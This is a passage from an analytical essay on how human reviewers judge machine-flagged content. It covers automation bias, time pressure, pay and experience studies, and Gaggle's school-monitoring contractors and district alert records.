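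Companies could plant known threats in a review queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested this with letters on a screen and found that planted targets, with feedback after each response, reduced the effect. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target planted most often, so planting bomb threats might do little to help reviewers catch notes about suicide. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Rewards help somewhat, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* rarity had a stronger influence than reward. In some experiments, people noticed the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit, and they corrected themselves when they had the chance. An undo button would fix those misses but not misses caused by ending the search early.

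Rarity can have the opposite effect when the category is vague. In prevalence-induced concept change, which Cox contrasts with the older effect, people who meet fewer clear examples of a category start to count milder ones. A reviewer who sees hardly any real threats might begin to escalate rude remarks. Feedback may affect which of the two happens, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools experiments to study its role. Many reviewers get no feedback about the items they dismiss, so the laboratory conditions without feedback are probably the better comparison.

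### Following the machine's advice

A flag is itself machine advice, and reviewers may also see a suggested category or a highlighted phrase. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice even when other information shows it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. In that research, people were especially likely to skip their own check when they had a lot else to think about.

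Quotas make reviewers judge machine flags under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of time pressure and AI advice together. In the second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. Half worked against timers. Some got no advice, some saw an AI's recommendation at the start, and some had to answer before they saw it. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best choice scored 1 and the second-best 0.5.

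| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Followed bad advice, no timer | Followed bad advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The advice helped a lot. Hurried people scored about 0.75 with it and 0.51 without it. But hurried people who saw the advice before answering also followed it much more often when it was wrong or second-best. Answering first seemed to protect them from this, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle. A manager who looked only at the average score would not notice that people were following more bad advice, because the gains from good advice offset the losses.

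An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found that time pressure did not significantly increase how often people followed bad advice. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If reviewers behave the same way, a quota could affect their work even in a queue without one. However, the puzzles gave people everything they needed on one screen, while a reviewer may have to look for the context.

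*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that professional reviewers worked faster when the target and the abusive phrase were marked in the text. Twenty-five reviewers at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts, averaging 18 seconds a post. They saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the general rule that each post was supposed to break, and a third with the markings. The general rule made no difference to their speed, while the markings saved 1.34 seconds a post. About a third of the reviewers became significantly faster. The three who slowed down had all started with the marked posts, when the material was still new to them.

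Accuracy didn't change, even on harmless posts that the explanations wrongly described as hateful. Each reviewer saw about 80 of these in each of the three parts, so the test had a fair chance of detecting a large automation bias. But the conditions favoured the reviewers, because 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, and people had prepared the explanations because the best software at the time produced poor ones. In a queue where 1% of flags are real, most such explanations would support false alarms. Calabrese and colleagues also cite an experiment in which wrong explanations persuaded crowd workers to change their minds about hate speech.

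In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers were also easily led. The 410 participants marked the themes in short excerpts from community conversations, mainly about Covid vaccination. When people worked alone, a majority of five agreed with only 40% of the labels chosen by the language model GPT-4. When they saw the model's labels first, a majority agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. People did as well on simple comprehension checks with the suggestions as without them, so they had not just stopped reading.

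The themes had no certain right answers, and some of the suggestions may have helped people notice something they would have missed. But the experiment shows that five people who see the same suggestion do not judge independently. With labels already highlighted on the screen, all five agreed on 38% of the model's labels, compared with 8% without help. In a two-level review, a shared suggestion would make the reviewers more likely to make the same mistakes, and it could raise their quality scores without making anyone more accurate.

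The researchers then used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4. Its score on a standard 0-to-1 measure rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. A company that trains and tests its classifier on reviewers' labels could overestimate the classifier's performance in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence, or several alternative labels, to reduce the influence of a single suggestion, but they did not test either.

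GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the two models in the experiment, are far behind the models of late 2026. People who follow a better model's advice will be right more often. The model's mistakes will also be rarer, and people are bad at noticing rare things. Sawyer and Hancock similarly say that the more email attacks a filter stops, the more likely a person is to miss one that gets through.

### Claims that reviewers have seen before

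People tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Reviewers who handle misinformation see the same false claims repeatedly, and some former reviewers told a reporter that the material had made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust.

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 199 professional reviewers, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their shifts at the outsourcing firm TaskUs. The reviewers first rated how interesting 16 headlines about Covid-19 were. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The paper reports this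 as a 7.1% increase, which is relative; the absolute difference is about three headlines in every hundred. Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines.

In a second experiment with 239 other reviewers, some rated the accuracy of the first 16 headlines instead of how interesting they were. Rating accuracy removed the effect of repetition for false headlines, as it had in larger samples of the general public in India and the Philippines. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, an earlier study of news headlines, had found the same. The estimates were less certain for the reviewers. Without the accuracy question, repetition raised their ratings of false headlines by 0.09 on a six-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.18, and the effect for true and false headlines together could have been zero. Several of the researchers worked at TaskUs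 and one worked at Google, though the team had registered its analysis plan in advance.

The effect of a single repetition is small compared with the 23-point rise in misses that Wolfe and colleagues found for rare targets. But Lin and colleagues point to evidence that the effect grows with further exposures, and a reviewer may see a popular rumour hundreds of times. The experiment also began by asking people whether a headline was interesting, which is not a reviewer's job. A reviewer who checks each claim for accuracy already has the protection that the prompt provides, but one who only checks whether a post matches a written rule may not. The experiment doesn't show whether a prompt still works after people have seen it for months.

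These experiments concern claims that a reviewer could come to believe. They are relevant to a queue of health rumours, where a reviewer who believes a false claim could dismiss the flag on it. A message about killing Jonah on Friday makes no such claim, and the experiments don't measure whether reviewers find the hundredth message of that kind less alarming than the first.

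## Evidence on pay, workload and experience

Critics of Gaggle object to its use of low-paid contract reviewers, but low pay and bad decisions can occur together without one causing the other. Higher pay could improve review by attracting better applicants, making reviewers try harder, or keeping them long enough to become good at the job. It could also spare them a second job that leaves them tired or that they do on another screen during a shift. Randomised experiments have mostly tested effort. The evidence on length of service is indirect, the evidence on applicants is thin, and there seems to be none on second jobs.

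### Paying more for small tasks

Many of the experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. In one 2009 task, described in The Penn Gazette, Mason and Watts had people put traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart in order. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, explain that Mason and Watts paid a fixed amount for each task and let people do as many as they liked. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Yin and colleagues don't find this surprising, because someone paid by the task earns more by doing the minimum and moving on. The same would apply to a reviewer paid by the item.

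A bonus did improve the work in a later experiment. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 people to find spelling mistakes in an article where the researchers had planted 20. Base pay was 50 cents. People learned of any bonus only after accepting the task, so it could not have attracted better workers. Some were promised an extra dollar whatever they did, and others would get it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other people found. Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than people with no bonus. The cost per person was $1.50 with the unconditional bonus and 97 cents with the conditional one.

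It may seem odd that a guaranteed dollar made people try harder. But clients on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, so a person with more money at stake has more reason to be careful. When the researchers promised the base pay to anyone who found even one mistake, people without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that maximises:

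p × P(base pay | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − cost of producing q

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and each P is the worker's estimate of the chance of getting that payment. Raising p or b encourages care only if the worker thinks careless work could cost them the money. A reviewer who believes nobody will discover a dismissed threat has no financial reason to look harder for threats, however good the pay.

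The size of a bonus matters up to a point. Ho and colleagues found that a five-cent bonus did little. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, bonuses from 4 to 32 cents, on top of one cent of base pay, all produced similar work, perhaps because even the smallest was large enough. Each person looked for five differences in each of two pairs of pictures. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 between the pairs, people's performance dropped by about 0.6 of a difference relative to people offered 4 cents throughout. A pay cut could therefore lower the quality of work even if the new rate would have been enough from the start.

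Bonuses also failed to improve results on some tasks. A bonus didn't help people transcribe heavily accented speech, although they got only about 75% of the words right without one. People who took longer on the transcription did no better, but in the spelling task each extra minute went with 0.42 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses can help only where extra effort improves the result.

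Some review tasks, such as scrolling up to find the chess tournament, take only effort, but others, such as understanding unfamiliar slang, take knowledge that a bonus can't supply. Ho and colleagues suggest a pilot that compares time spent with quality. A company could do this for each queue, using items with known answers. It would need to compare reviewers on the same items, because hard items that take longer could otherwise hide the benefit of care.

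### Paying for accurate judgments

Newer experiments use tasks that are closer to review. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Half could earn an extra £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. They took 27% longer per picture than the others and were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2%.

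Clear instructions made a bigger difference. People given specific rules about steps, kerbs and ramps were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for those told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Part of this gap arises because the researchers used the same specific rules to decide which answers were right. A platform that judges reviewers by its own rulebook would see a similar gain, but the improvement might be more in consistency than in catching harm.

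The £3 bonus would not work in a queue where 1% of flags are real, because a reviewer who dismissed everything unread would get at least eight out of ten right more than 99.9% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a related problem with people checking an accurate AI's output. As the AI's mistakes become rarer, people lose less by accepting everything, and the payment needed to keep them checking grows without limit. The paper proposes hiding test items in the work and paying people for getting those right, so that the incentive depends on how often the tests appear rather than how often the AI is wrong. In a review queue, the tests would have to include planted threats.

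*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tried hidden tests on 90 people who labelled items from a dataset used to make chatbots safer. Those who passed the tests were more accurate on the other items. The tests could therefore identify careful workers, but this comparison doesn't show that the study's bonus made anyone careful.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no benefit from offering a bonus for accuracy. They told 2,784 people that an AI had extracted greenhouse-gas figures from company reports, and asked them to check the figures. Half were told that the most accurate tenth would earn an extra £0.75. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required an understanding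 of the rules, so a lack of knowledge partly limited their accuracy.

A small change in workload did affect participants' decisions. Those who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure made fewer rejections, including fewer rejections of figures that were right. The effect was modest, but it is consistent with the theoretical prediction that reviewers escalate fewer items when they have to fill in a form to do so.

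Paying people to agree with others can improve accuracy. In *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, workers did best when their pay depended on predicting how fellow workers would answer. This can be consistent with the theory of yes-men. The correct answer is often the best guess about what many strangers will say, but this is less true when a reviewer is guessing what a single manager with familiar habits will say.

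### What patent examiners did with less time

The people in these experiments worked for minutes or hours, and few had much to lose. Examiners at the US Patent Office screen applications for years, and researchers can compare their decisions with those of other offices. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used the fact that the Office expects examiners to spend 10% to 15% less time on an application each time they move up a grade.

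The study covers more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. It compares each examiner's decisions at different grades, which separates the effect of promotion from differences between people who do and don't get promoted. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so it's unlikely that promoted examiners received better applications.

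Patent examiners must grant a patent unless they can explain why the application fails. Obviousness is one of the most laborious grounds to prove, because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier documents. A shortage of time should therefore lead to more grants.

| Examiner's grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, allowing separately for years of experience |
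|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, with partial authority to sign off | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

As the time allowed fell by about half, grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also relied less on obviousness when they rejected applications, and they contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7, the Office would issue about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

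Granting more patents could still have been the right decision, so the study also looked at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had sought protection in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Overall, 44% had succeeded at both offices, but the rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7. The foreign offices make mistakes too, but it is hard to see why they would be harsher on inventions that a more senior US examiner had reviewed.

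Promotion also brings higher pay and, at the top two steps in the table, less supervision. Higher pay is unlikely to explain the jump in grant rates, because examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing review time, and their grant rates tended to fall during those years. Grant rates also jumped at lower promotions, where the formal level of supervision stayed the same. Supervisors may have informally checked less, so the study can't rule out weaker supervision as a cause. But the most time-consuming kind of rejection declined most, which suggests that examiners granted more because they had less review time.

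The effect may be much larger or smaller for content reviewers, who spend seconds or minutes on an item, than for patent examiners, who spend an average of 19 hours. The more useful finding is that hurried examiners tended to make the decision that took less work, as theory predicts for reviewers under a quota.

### Experience and turnover

The patent study also shows how experience can improve screening. Among examiners who spent years at the same grade, grant rates eventually fell and rejections for obviousness became more common. After nine years at GS-14, the grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than on arrival. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learned to make the harder case for rejection, until a promotion again cut the time they had for review. The evidence for the lower grades comes mainly from examiners who waited longer for promotion, who may not be typical.

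With grade held constant, examiners' grant rates rose by 7 or 8 percentage points in the first few years, then gradually fell back to the starting level after 14 years or more. Frakes and Wasserman say their findings challenge the common belief that keeping examiners longer is vital to patent quality. An employer that demands faster work from experienced staff may lose much of the benefit of their experience. The same could happen at a review company that raised the item quota for its veterans.

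The cost of losing people is easier to see in some jobs. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project in which new workers typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to label videos with 90% accuracy. Training was the project's largest cost. If reviewing took three months to learn, someone who left after six months would have spent half their time in the job below standard, compared with a twelfth for someone who stayed three years.

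Simpler tasks leave less to learn. In the wheelchair experiment by Laux and colleagues, people who had labelled data before were only about 2 percentage points more accurate, and even that difference was uncertain. People improved during the task, but mainly at recognising entrances without barriers, which were already easier. A reviewer could similarly become faster and more confident with harmless items without getting better at spotting threats.

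Practice can also change how much help people need. Fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) improved until AI assistance no longer made them significantly more accurate, and assistance that steered them towards the AI's answer made them worse. At a company with high turnover, the same software might therefore help new reviewers and mislead the few experienced ones.

These studies measure learning, but none compares error rates before and after experienced staff leave. The people who stay may also have been better from the start.

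### Applicants and second jobs

Researchers measuring how pay affects effort have to stop it from also changing who takes part. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited people first and assigned them a rate of pay afterwards, because most would otherwise have chosen the better-paid task. An employer who advertises higher pay wants it to change who applies, so these experiments may understate what a raise would do.

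Pay affects who is willing to work. Mechanical Turk workers surveyed in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average, and most said they wanted to match what they could earn elsewhere. But a larger pool of applicants isn't necessarily a better one. In *Crowd IQ* (2012), Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave an IQ test to groups of Mechanical Turk workers. Groups with good reputations did better, while higher pay did not consistently raise scores. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports an experiment in which higher pay sometimes made people less accurate at labelling images of disasters.

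One worker in the survey suggested this may be because very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them. Reviewers with a steady job and an endless queue don't have to compete for tasks, so this is a poor argument against paying them more.

It is also unclear which applicants a company should prefer. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about moral identity agreed less with experts about which tweets were misogynistic hate speech. The researchers suggest that workers had to suppress their own values to give the expected answers. Higher pay would not obviously attract more people with either trait.

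Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers hold second jobs, how often they do something else during a shift, or whether better pay would change either. These could plausibly harm reviews, because distraction encourages automation bias. But a second job might do no harm if the reviewer works it outside the shift and gets enough sleep.

### The missing study of pay and accuracy

No published study appears to link reviewers' pay to the accuracy of their decisions in a working content-review system. The hate speech study covers a similar subject, but it did not compare rates of pay, and its workers were not reviewing a live queue.

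A company could run the experiment itself. It would hire reviewers at one advertised rate, raise the pay of a random half, and plant the same known threats and harmless items in everyone's queue. It would have to keep item quotas the same so that workload didn't change along with pay. Following both halves for a year or more could show whether better-paid reviewers stayed longer and whether those who stayed became more accurate. The company could ask about second jobs in a confidential survey. To find out whether pay changes who applies, it would also have to advertise different rates in randomly chosen places.

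If higher pay raised sensitivity from 85% to 90%, the company would need only about 700 decisions on planted threats in each half of the experiment, or seven from each of 100 reviewers, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some reviewers were much better than others. Without planted threats, and with 1% of flags real, each half would have to review nearly 70,000 flags, and someone would have to determine whether each one was real.

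Researchers could make a weaker comparison from existing records. If an outsourcing firm had raised pay at one site but not at another, independent checkers could reread samples of decisions made at both sites before and after the raise. The firm's own quality scores would be a poor substitute for these independent checks.

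## School monitoring: reviewers' accounts, company statements and district records

Nobody seems to have run that experiment at a school monitoring company. But former reviewers at Gaggle have described their work, its executives have answered questions from reporters and senators, and some records of its alerts have become available from school districts. The reviewers know how they made decisions but seldom found out whether they were right. School officials can find out what prompted an alert, but they never see what reviewers dismissed. The companies could combine the two kinds of information, but they don't disclose figures such as the rate of false alerts, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report.

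### Twelve seconds an item

*Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022), published by the education news site The 74, draws on interviews with eight former Gaggle reviewers. Gaggle paid its reviewers $10 an hour on month-to-month contracts and pressed them to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds for about 3 cents each. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 50 words in 12 seconds, which is enough for the message about Jonah and a few lines around it, but not for a long chat.

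The contractors applied online and started work without an interview. Their training was a slideshow and an online quiz. None of those interviewed had worked in school safety, security or mental health before; they came from fields such as retail and customer service. As many as 600 contractors worked for Gaggle at a time, alongside about two dozen employees, who had benefits and longer training.

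The quota is an average, so a reviewer can save time on easy items and spend it on hard ones. One anonymous contractor said he was relieved to see run-of-the-mill chatter because it raised his hourly count and let him give more attention to the items that needed it. Another contractor, Conor Scott, said that "99% of the time" the software had flagged ordinary material such as pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. If 297 of an hour's 300 items took ten seconds each, a reviewer would have three and a half minutes for each of the other three. The quota therefore allowed some careful reading, if the reviewer could tell at a glance which items needed it. The anonymous contractor still found that he had too little time for long, sensitive conversations between students.

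Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's founder and chief executive, rejected the complaint about speed. "Some people are not fast decision-makers," he told Keierleber, and suggested that the job might not suit them. People do differ in speed, but a quota doesn't select for accurate reviewers, because someone who barely reads can meet it as easily as someone who reads fast. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment with headlines, even a mild time limit made people less accurate on average.

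Megan Waskiewicz, who worked as a contractor for about a year, sometimes reviewed items from the top of the bleachers while one of her children played basketball. "In all honesty I was sort of half-assing it," she said, citing the pay as one reason. This is direct testimony that low pay reduced a reviewer's effort, but it comes from one person, who also complained about inconsistent instructions and the quota. A Gaggle executive said the company could not stop contractors from working in public places and relied on their work ethic.

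Patterson defended the use of contractors on grounds of cost, saying that school districts have "very limited budgets" and "there have to be some tradeoffs". Gaggle reported in an advertisement in a METAA buyers' guide (2022) that its safety team spent 357,074 hours reviewing in the 2020–21 school year, for 5.2 million students. If contractors had worked all those hours, doubling their pay from $10 to $20 an hour would have added about 69 cents per student. Gaggle told the senators that it typically charged less than $6 per student a year. A district might well have refused to pay a tenth more, but the saving from the lower pay was small compared with the price of the service.

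The same total suggests that contractors worked few hours. If two dozen employees worked full time, 600 contractors would have averaged about ten hours and $100 a week. Many would have needed other income, and former reviewers complained of having to scramble for hours.

The eight former workers are not a random sample. At least one approached the reporter, and people who disliked a job may be keener to talk about it. But the evidence on hiring and training doesn't depend only on them, because Patterson confirmed that contractors started without interviews and other executives said the work needed little training. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. None of the accounts includes a known case of a hurried reviewer dismissing a threat, though contractors would rarely have heard about one.

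### When managers disagreed with a reviewer

Molly McElligott was an employee on Gaggle's safety team, which handles what the contractors escalate. She spent five months at the company in 2021 before moving to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office. She told Keierleber that two weeks of disorganised training left her and other new reviewers "more confused than when we started". She said the company held them to "strict rules of right and wrong decisions", but in practice they were "being judged against our managers' opinions" of what was concerning.

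She gave two examples. In the first, she worried about a possible inappropriate relationship between a child and an adult, and was told she was "being overdramatic". In the second, she raised an alert about an item that made her think of trafficking or child sexual abuse because it contained "clear sexual plans to meet up", and was told it was less serious than she thought.

Her managers may have been right, since they might have known, for instance, that the two people planning to meet were classmates of the same age. Keierleber doesn't report what the managers had read, whether a school heard about either item, or what happened to the children, so we can't conclude from McElligott's account that Gaggle missed a case of abuse.

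It does make the theory of yes-men more concrete. A reviewer who is told twice that she is overreacting has a reason to let the next such item go, whether or not her managers were right. If managers' opinions also decide which answers count as correct, a reviewer who disagrees with a mistaken manager will be scored as wrong.

Patterson acknowledged that some items fall in gray areas and that human discretion affects what reaches schools, but he said those items are not the most urgent. This is somewhat reassuring about jokes and lingerie advertisements, which contractors also found hard to classify, but less so about McElligott's second example. If she read it correctly, it was urgent, and it became a gray area only because a manager disagreed.

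Gaggle does escalate contact between adults and children. In its letter to the senators, Gaggle said its software intercepted explicit videos that a Michigan man had emailed to an 11-year-old in New York State. Its safety team alerted the district, and a four-month police investigation found that he had been grooming several other children. But a conversation that might be grooming can require much more interpretation than explicit videos do.

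The letter also shows roughly how the second level of reviewers judged urgency. In 2020–21 they phoned schools in response to 11% of the alerts for nudity and sexual content, 6% of those for suicide and self-harm and 4% of those for violence towards others. For harassment, they made 39 calls and sent 25,816 emails. The high share for sexual content may reflect the legal duty to report suspected images of child abuse. The figures have no separate category for possible relationships between a child and an adult, so they don't show how often reviewers escalated these.

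### What Gaggle told the senators

In September 2021, three senators asked Gaggle how its monitoring worked. The company replied that it used a "highly trained content review team", whose members read beyond the flagged sentence for context. It did not say that low-paid contractors did the first review. Patterson later told Keierleber that the company "didn't have nearly enough time" to answer the senators' questions and had not wanted to reveal proprietary information.

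When Keierleber asked about the contractors, executives said these workers used "common sense" and did not need much training. Paget Hetherington, a spokeswoman, called them "the very, very first pass". These statements are hard to reconcile with the letter, in which Gaggle attributed the first reading to its "trained human review team". If the company used that phrase to mean only its employees, it left out most of the people who read students' messages.

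Hetherington also said that untrained people could do the job because they pass on a word or phrase if there is "any possible doubt" about it. This design makes sense because a first reviewer with a low threshold misses little, and a better-trained second reviewer can remove the false alarms. But it works only if the second reviewers have time to read what they receive. Gaggle sent schools 360,391 alerts in 2020–21. If two dozen employees working 2,000 hours a year had sent them all, each would have had about eight minutes per alert, including any phone call. That time would also have had to cover the items they read and decided not to send.

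It is also unclear whether contractors passed on everything doubtful. Waskiewicz knew she could lose the job immediately if she failed to distinguish ordinary chatter from possible threats within a few seconds. That could make a reviewer afraid of dismissing too much or escalating too much, depending on which mistakes the company noticed. Neither side gave figures for how often contractors escalated items or employees overruled them.

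Hetherington said contractors saw "small snippets of text" and no identifying information, while contractors described long chat logs, nude photographs and sometimes students' names. Both accounts of the names could be partly true, because software can remove the account holder's name from the screen but leave a friend's name in the text.

Some of the testimony strongly favours the service. Gaggle told the senators that the principal of Keene High School received an alert one Friday evening about a student at risk of suicide, while the district's information system was down. He and the chief of police raced to the school to find the parents' phone number on paper. They reached the mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills. The principal was sure that the girl would otherwise have killed herself.

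Susan Enfield, then superintendent of Highline Public Schools near Seattle, told Keierleber about a suicide note that Gaggle detected early one morning, in time for officials to act. Gaggle had named Enfield to the senators as a reference, so she was not a neutral choice of witness, but she was describing her own district. McElligott had also found a student's suicide note and said that being able to help had made the day worthwhile. Several of the other former reviewers also believed they had kept children safe.

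These cases are good evidence that real emergencies can pass through both levels of review quickly. They don't show how many failed to, because Gaggle chose the examples in its letter and a district that never received an alert about a student would have no case to report.

### Hasty labels as training data

Reviewers' decisions also affect which messages the software flags in future. Gaggle told the senators that it used 45 million labelled items for training and tested each new model on a separate 25 million. Labelling all 70 million at 300 an hour would take over 233,000 hours. Two dozen employees could not have done that in a year, so unless the labels built up over a long time, most probably came from contractors' ordinary work.

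Random mistakes by contractors may do only modest damage, because a model trained on millions of examples can learn the general pattern even if some labels are wrong. Mistakes that many reviewers share are worse, because the model learns them too. If hurried contractors routinely dismiss threats in gaming chats, the model will learn to treat such messages as "not relevant" and flag fewer of them. Even careful reviewers can't correct the error in messages that are never flagged for them to see.

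As the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggested, testing on more of the same labels won't reveal this, because they contain the same mistakes.

Wrong dismissals are especially likely to go uncorrected at Gaggle because its procedure includes no routine second review of dismissals and because, according to the letter, schools sent it no information about specific students in 2021. The company might therefore never learn that a threat it had labelled "not relevant" was real, or that an alert it had labelled "concerning" was about a short story.

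Gaggle can change its keyword list much more easily than habits like these, because a word on a list is easier to find and delete than a tendency a model has learned from millions of labels. The company used to flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which it said protected students from harassment. As a result, the anonymous contractor read chats in which children came out to their friends. *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that Gaggle stopped flagging such words in 2023.

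More recently, Gaggle has said that student safety experts continuously train, audit and refine its models. Such audits could catch shared mistakes if the experts reread enough dismissed items, but Gaggle has not said how many they reread. Nobody outside the company has measured how much harm hasty labels do, so the loop is still only a plausible risk.

### What reached the schools

Gaggle's national totals have changed a good deal since its letter. The table draws on the letter, the METAA advertisement and a press release from Gaggle (2025).

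| | 2020–21 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 10.1 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Alerts to schools | 360,391 | 482,203 |
| Alerts per million items | 36 | 70 |
| Emergency phone calls | 20,085 | 26,855 |
| Lives Gaggle says it saved | 1,408 | 1,088 |

Alerts per item nearly doubled. Students may have been in more trouble, the software may have become better at detecting it, or reviewers may have become more willing to escalate. Gaggle may also have changed what it counts as an item. The number of lives Gaggle says it saved fell by almost a quarter, while emergency calls rose by a third. Gaggle doesn't explain how it decides that a call saved a life, so the figures don't show whether the additional calls were less useful.

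District records are more informative because someone at the school has looked into the alerts. The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, which began using Gaggle in November 2023. Lurye obtained data on more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. Natasha Torkzaban, a student, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

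Under Gaggle's procedure, people should have approved all of these alerts. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes the same human check, and *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) describes the system in Lawrence as a combination of AI and human moderators. But the published figures don't show who read each item or for how long.

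Officials called students in a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had supposedly detected nudity. The photographs had automatically disappeared from the students' Google Drives, but backup copies showed that the alarm was false. It is unclear whether the software removed the pictures before any reviewer saw them or a reviewer looked at them and made the same mistake.

If reviewers did approve every alert, about one in three of those they approved was worth sending by the officials' standard. That is far better than the software's raw flags, under 3% of which led to an alert, according to Gaggle, but officials still received two nonissues for every alert they took seriously. Reviewers could probably have recognised many of the homework assignments by reading more of the document. Some may not have had the time, in which case the remedy would be to give them more. Others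 may have followed the rule that anything doubtful goes on to the next person, and the remedy for that would be a higher threshold.

"Nonissue" is also a looser term than "false alarm", and Lurye's article doesn't define it. Officials might use it for a joke, a minor breach of the rules or a real problem that a counsellor already knew about. In Minneapolis, Gaggle alerted a school counsellor after Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a 14-year-old student, wrote in a class assignment about a past suicide attempt and how music had helped afterwards. The reviewers were right that the text was about suicide, but the student was describing a recovery and saw the alert as a violation of privacy. Officials could disagree about whether this was a nonissue or a good reason for a conversation.

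Some school staff don't regard harmless alerts as errors. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that an alert lets her meet a student she may not have met before. By that standard, almost any alert is worth sending. In Lawrence, a school board member defended the system as a trade "for the greater good", and officials said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Dozens would be a small share of 1,200 alerts, but detecting one such threat could matter more than avoiding hundreds of needless meetings.

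When reporters asked the Vancouver district what kind of content Gaggle flagged, it accidentally gave them links, without password protection, to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Gaggle had flagged more than 1,000 for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Many were serious, but others included an essay about the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends. The reporters didn't publish the proportion that were serious, so the documents can't be used to check the two-thirds figure from Lawrence.

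Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of an alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At an arts school in the district, the share was about one in four, perhaps because students there produce more fiction and images that look like signs of trouble. One student there was called in after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene.

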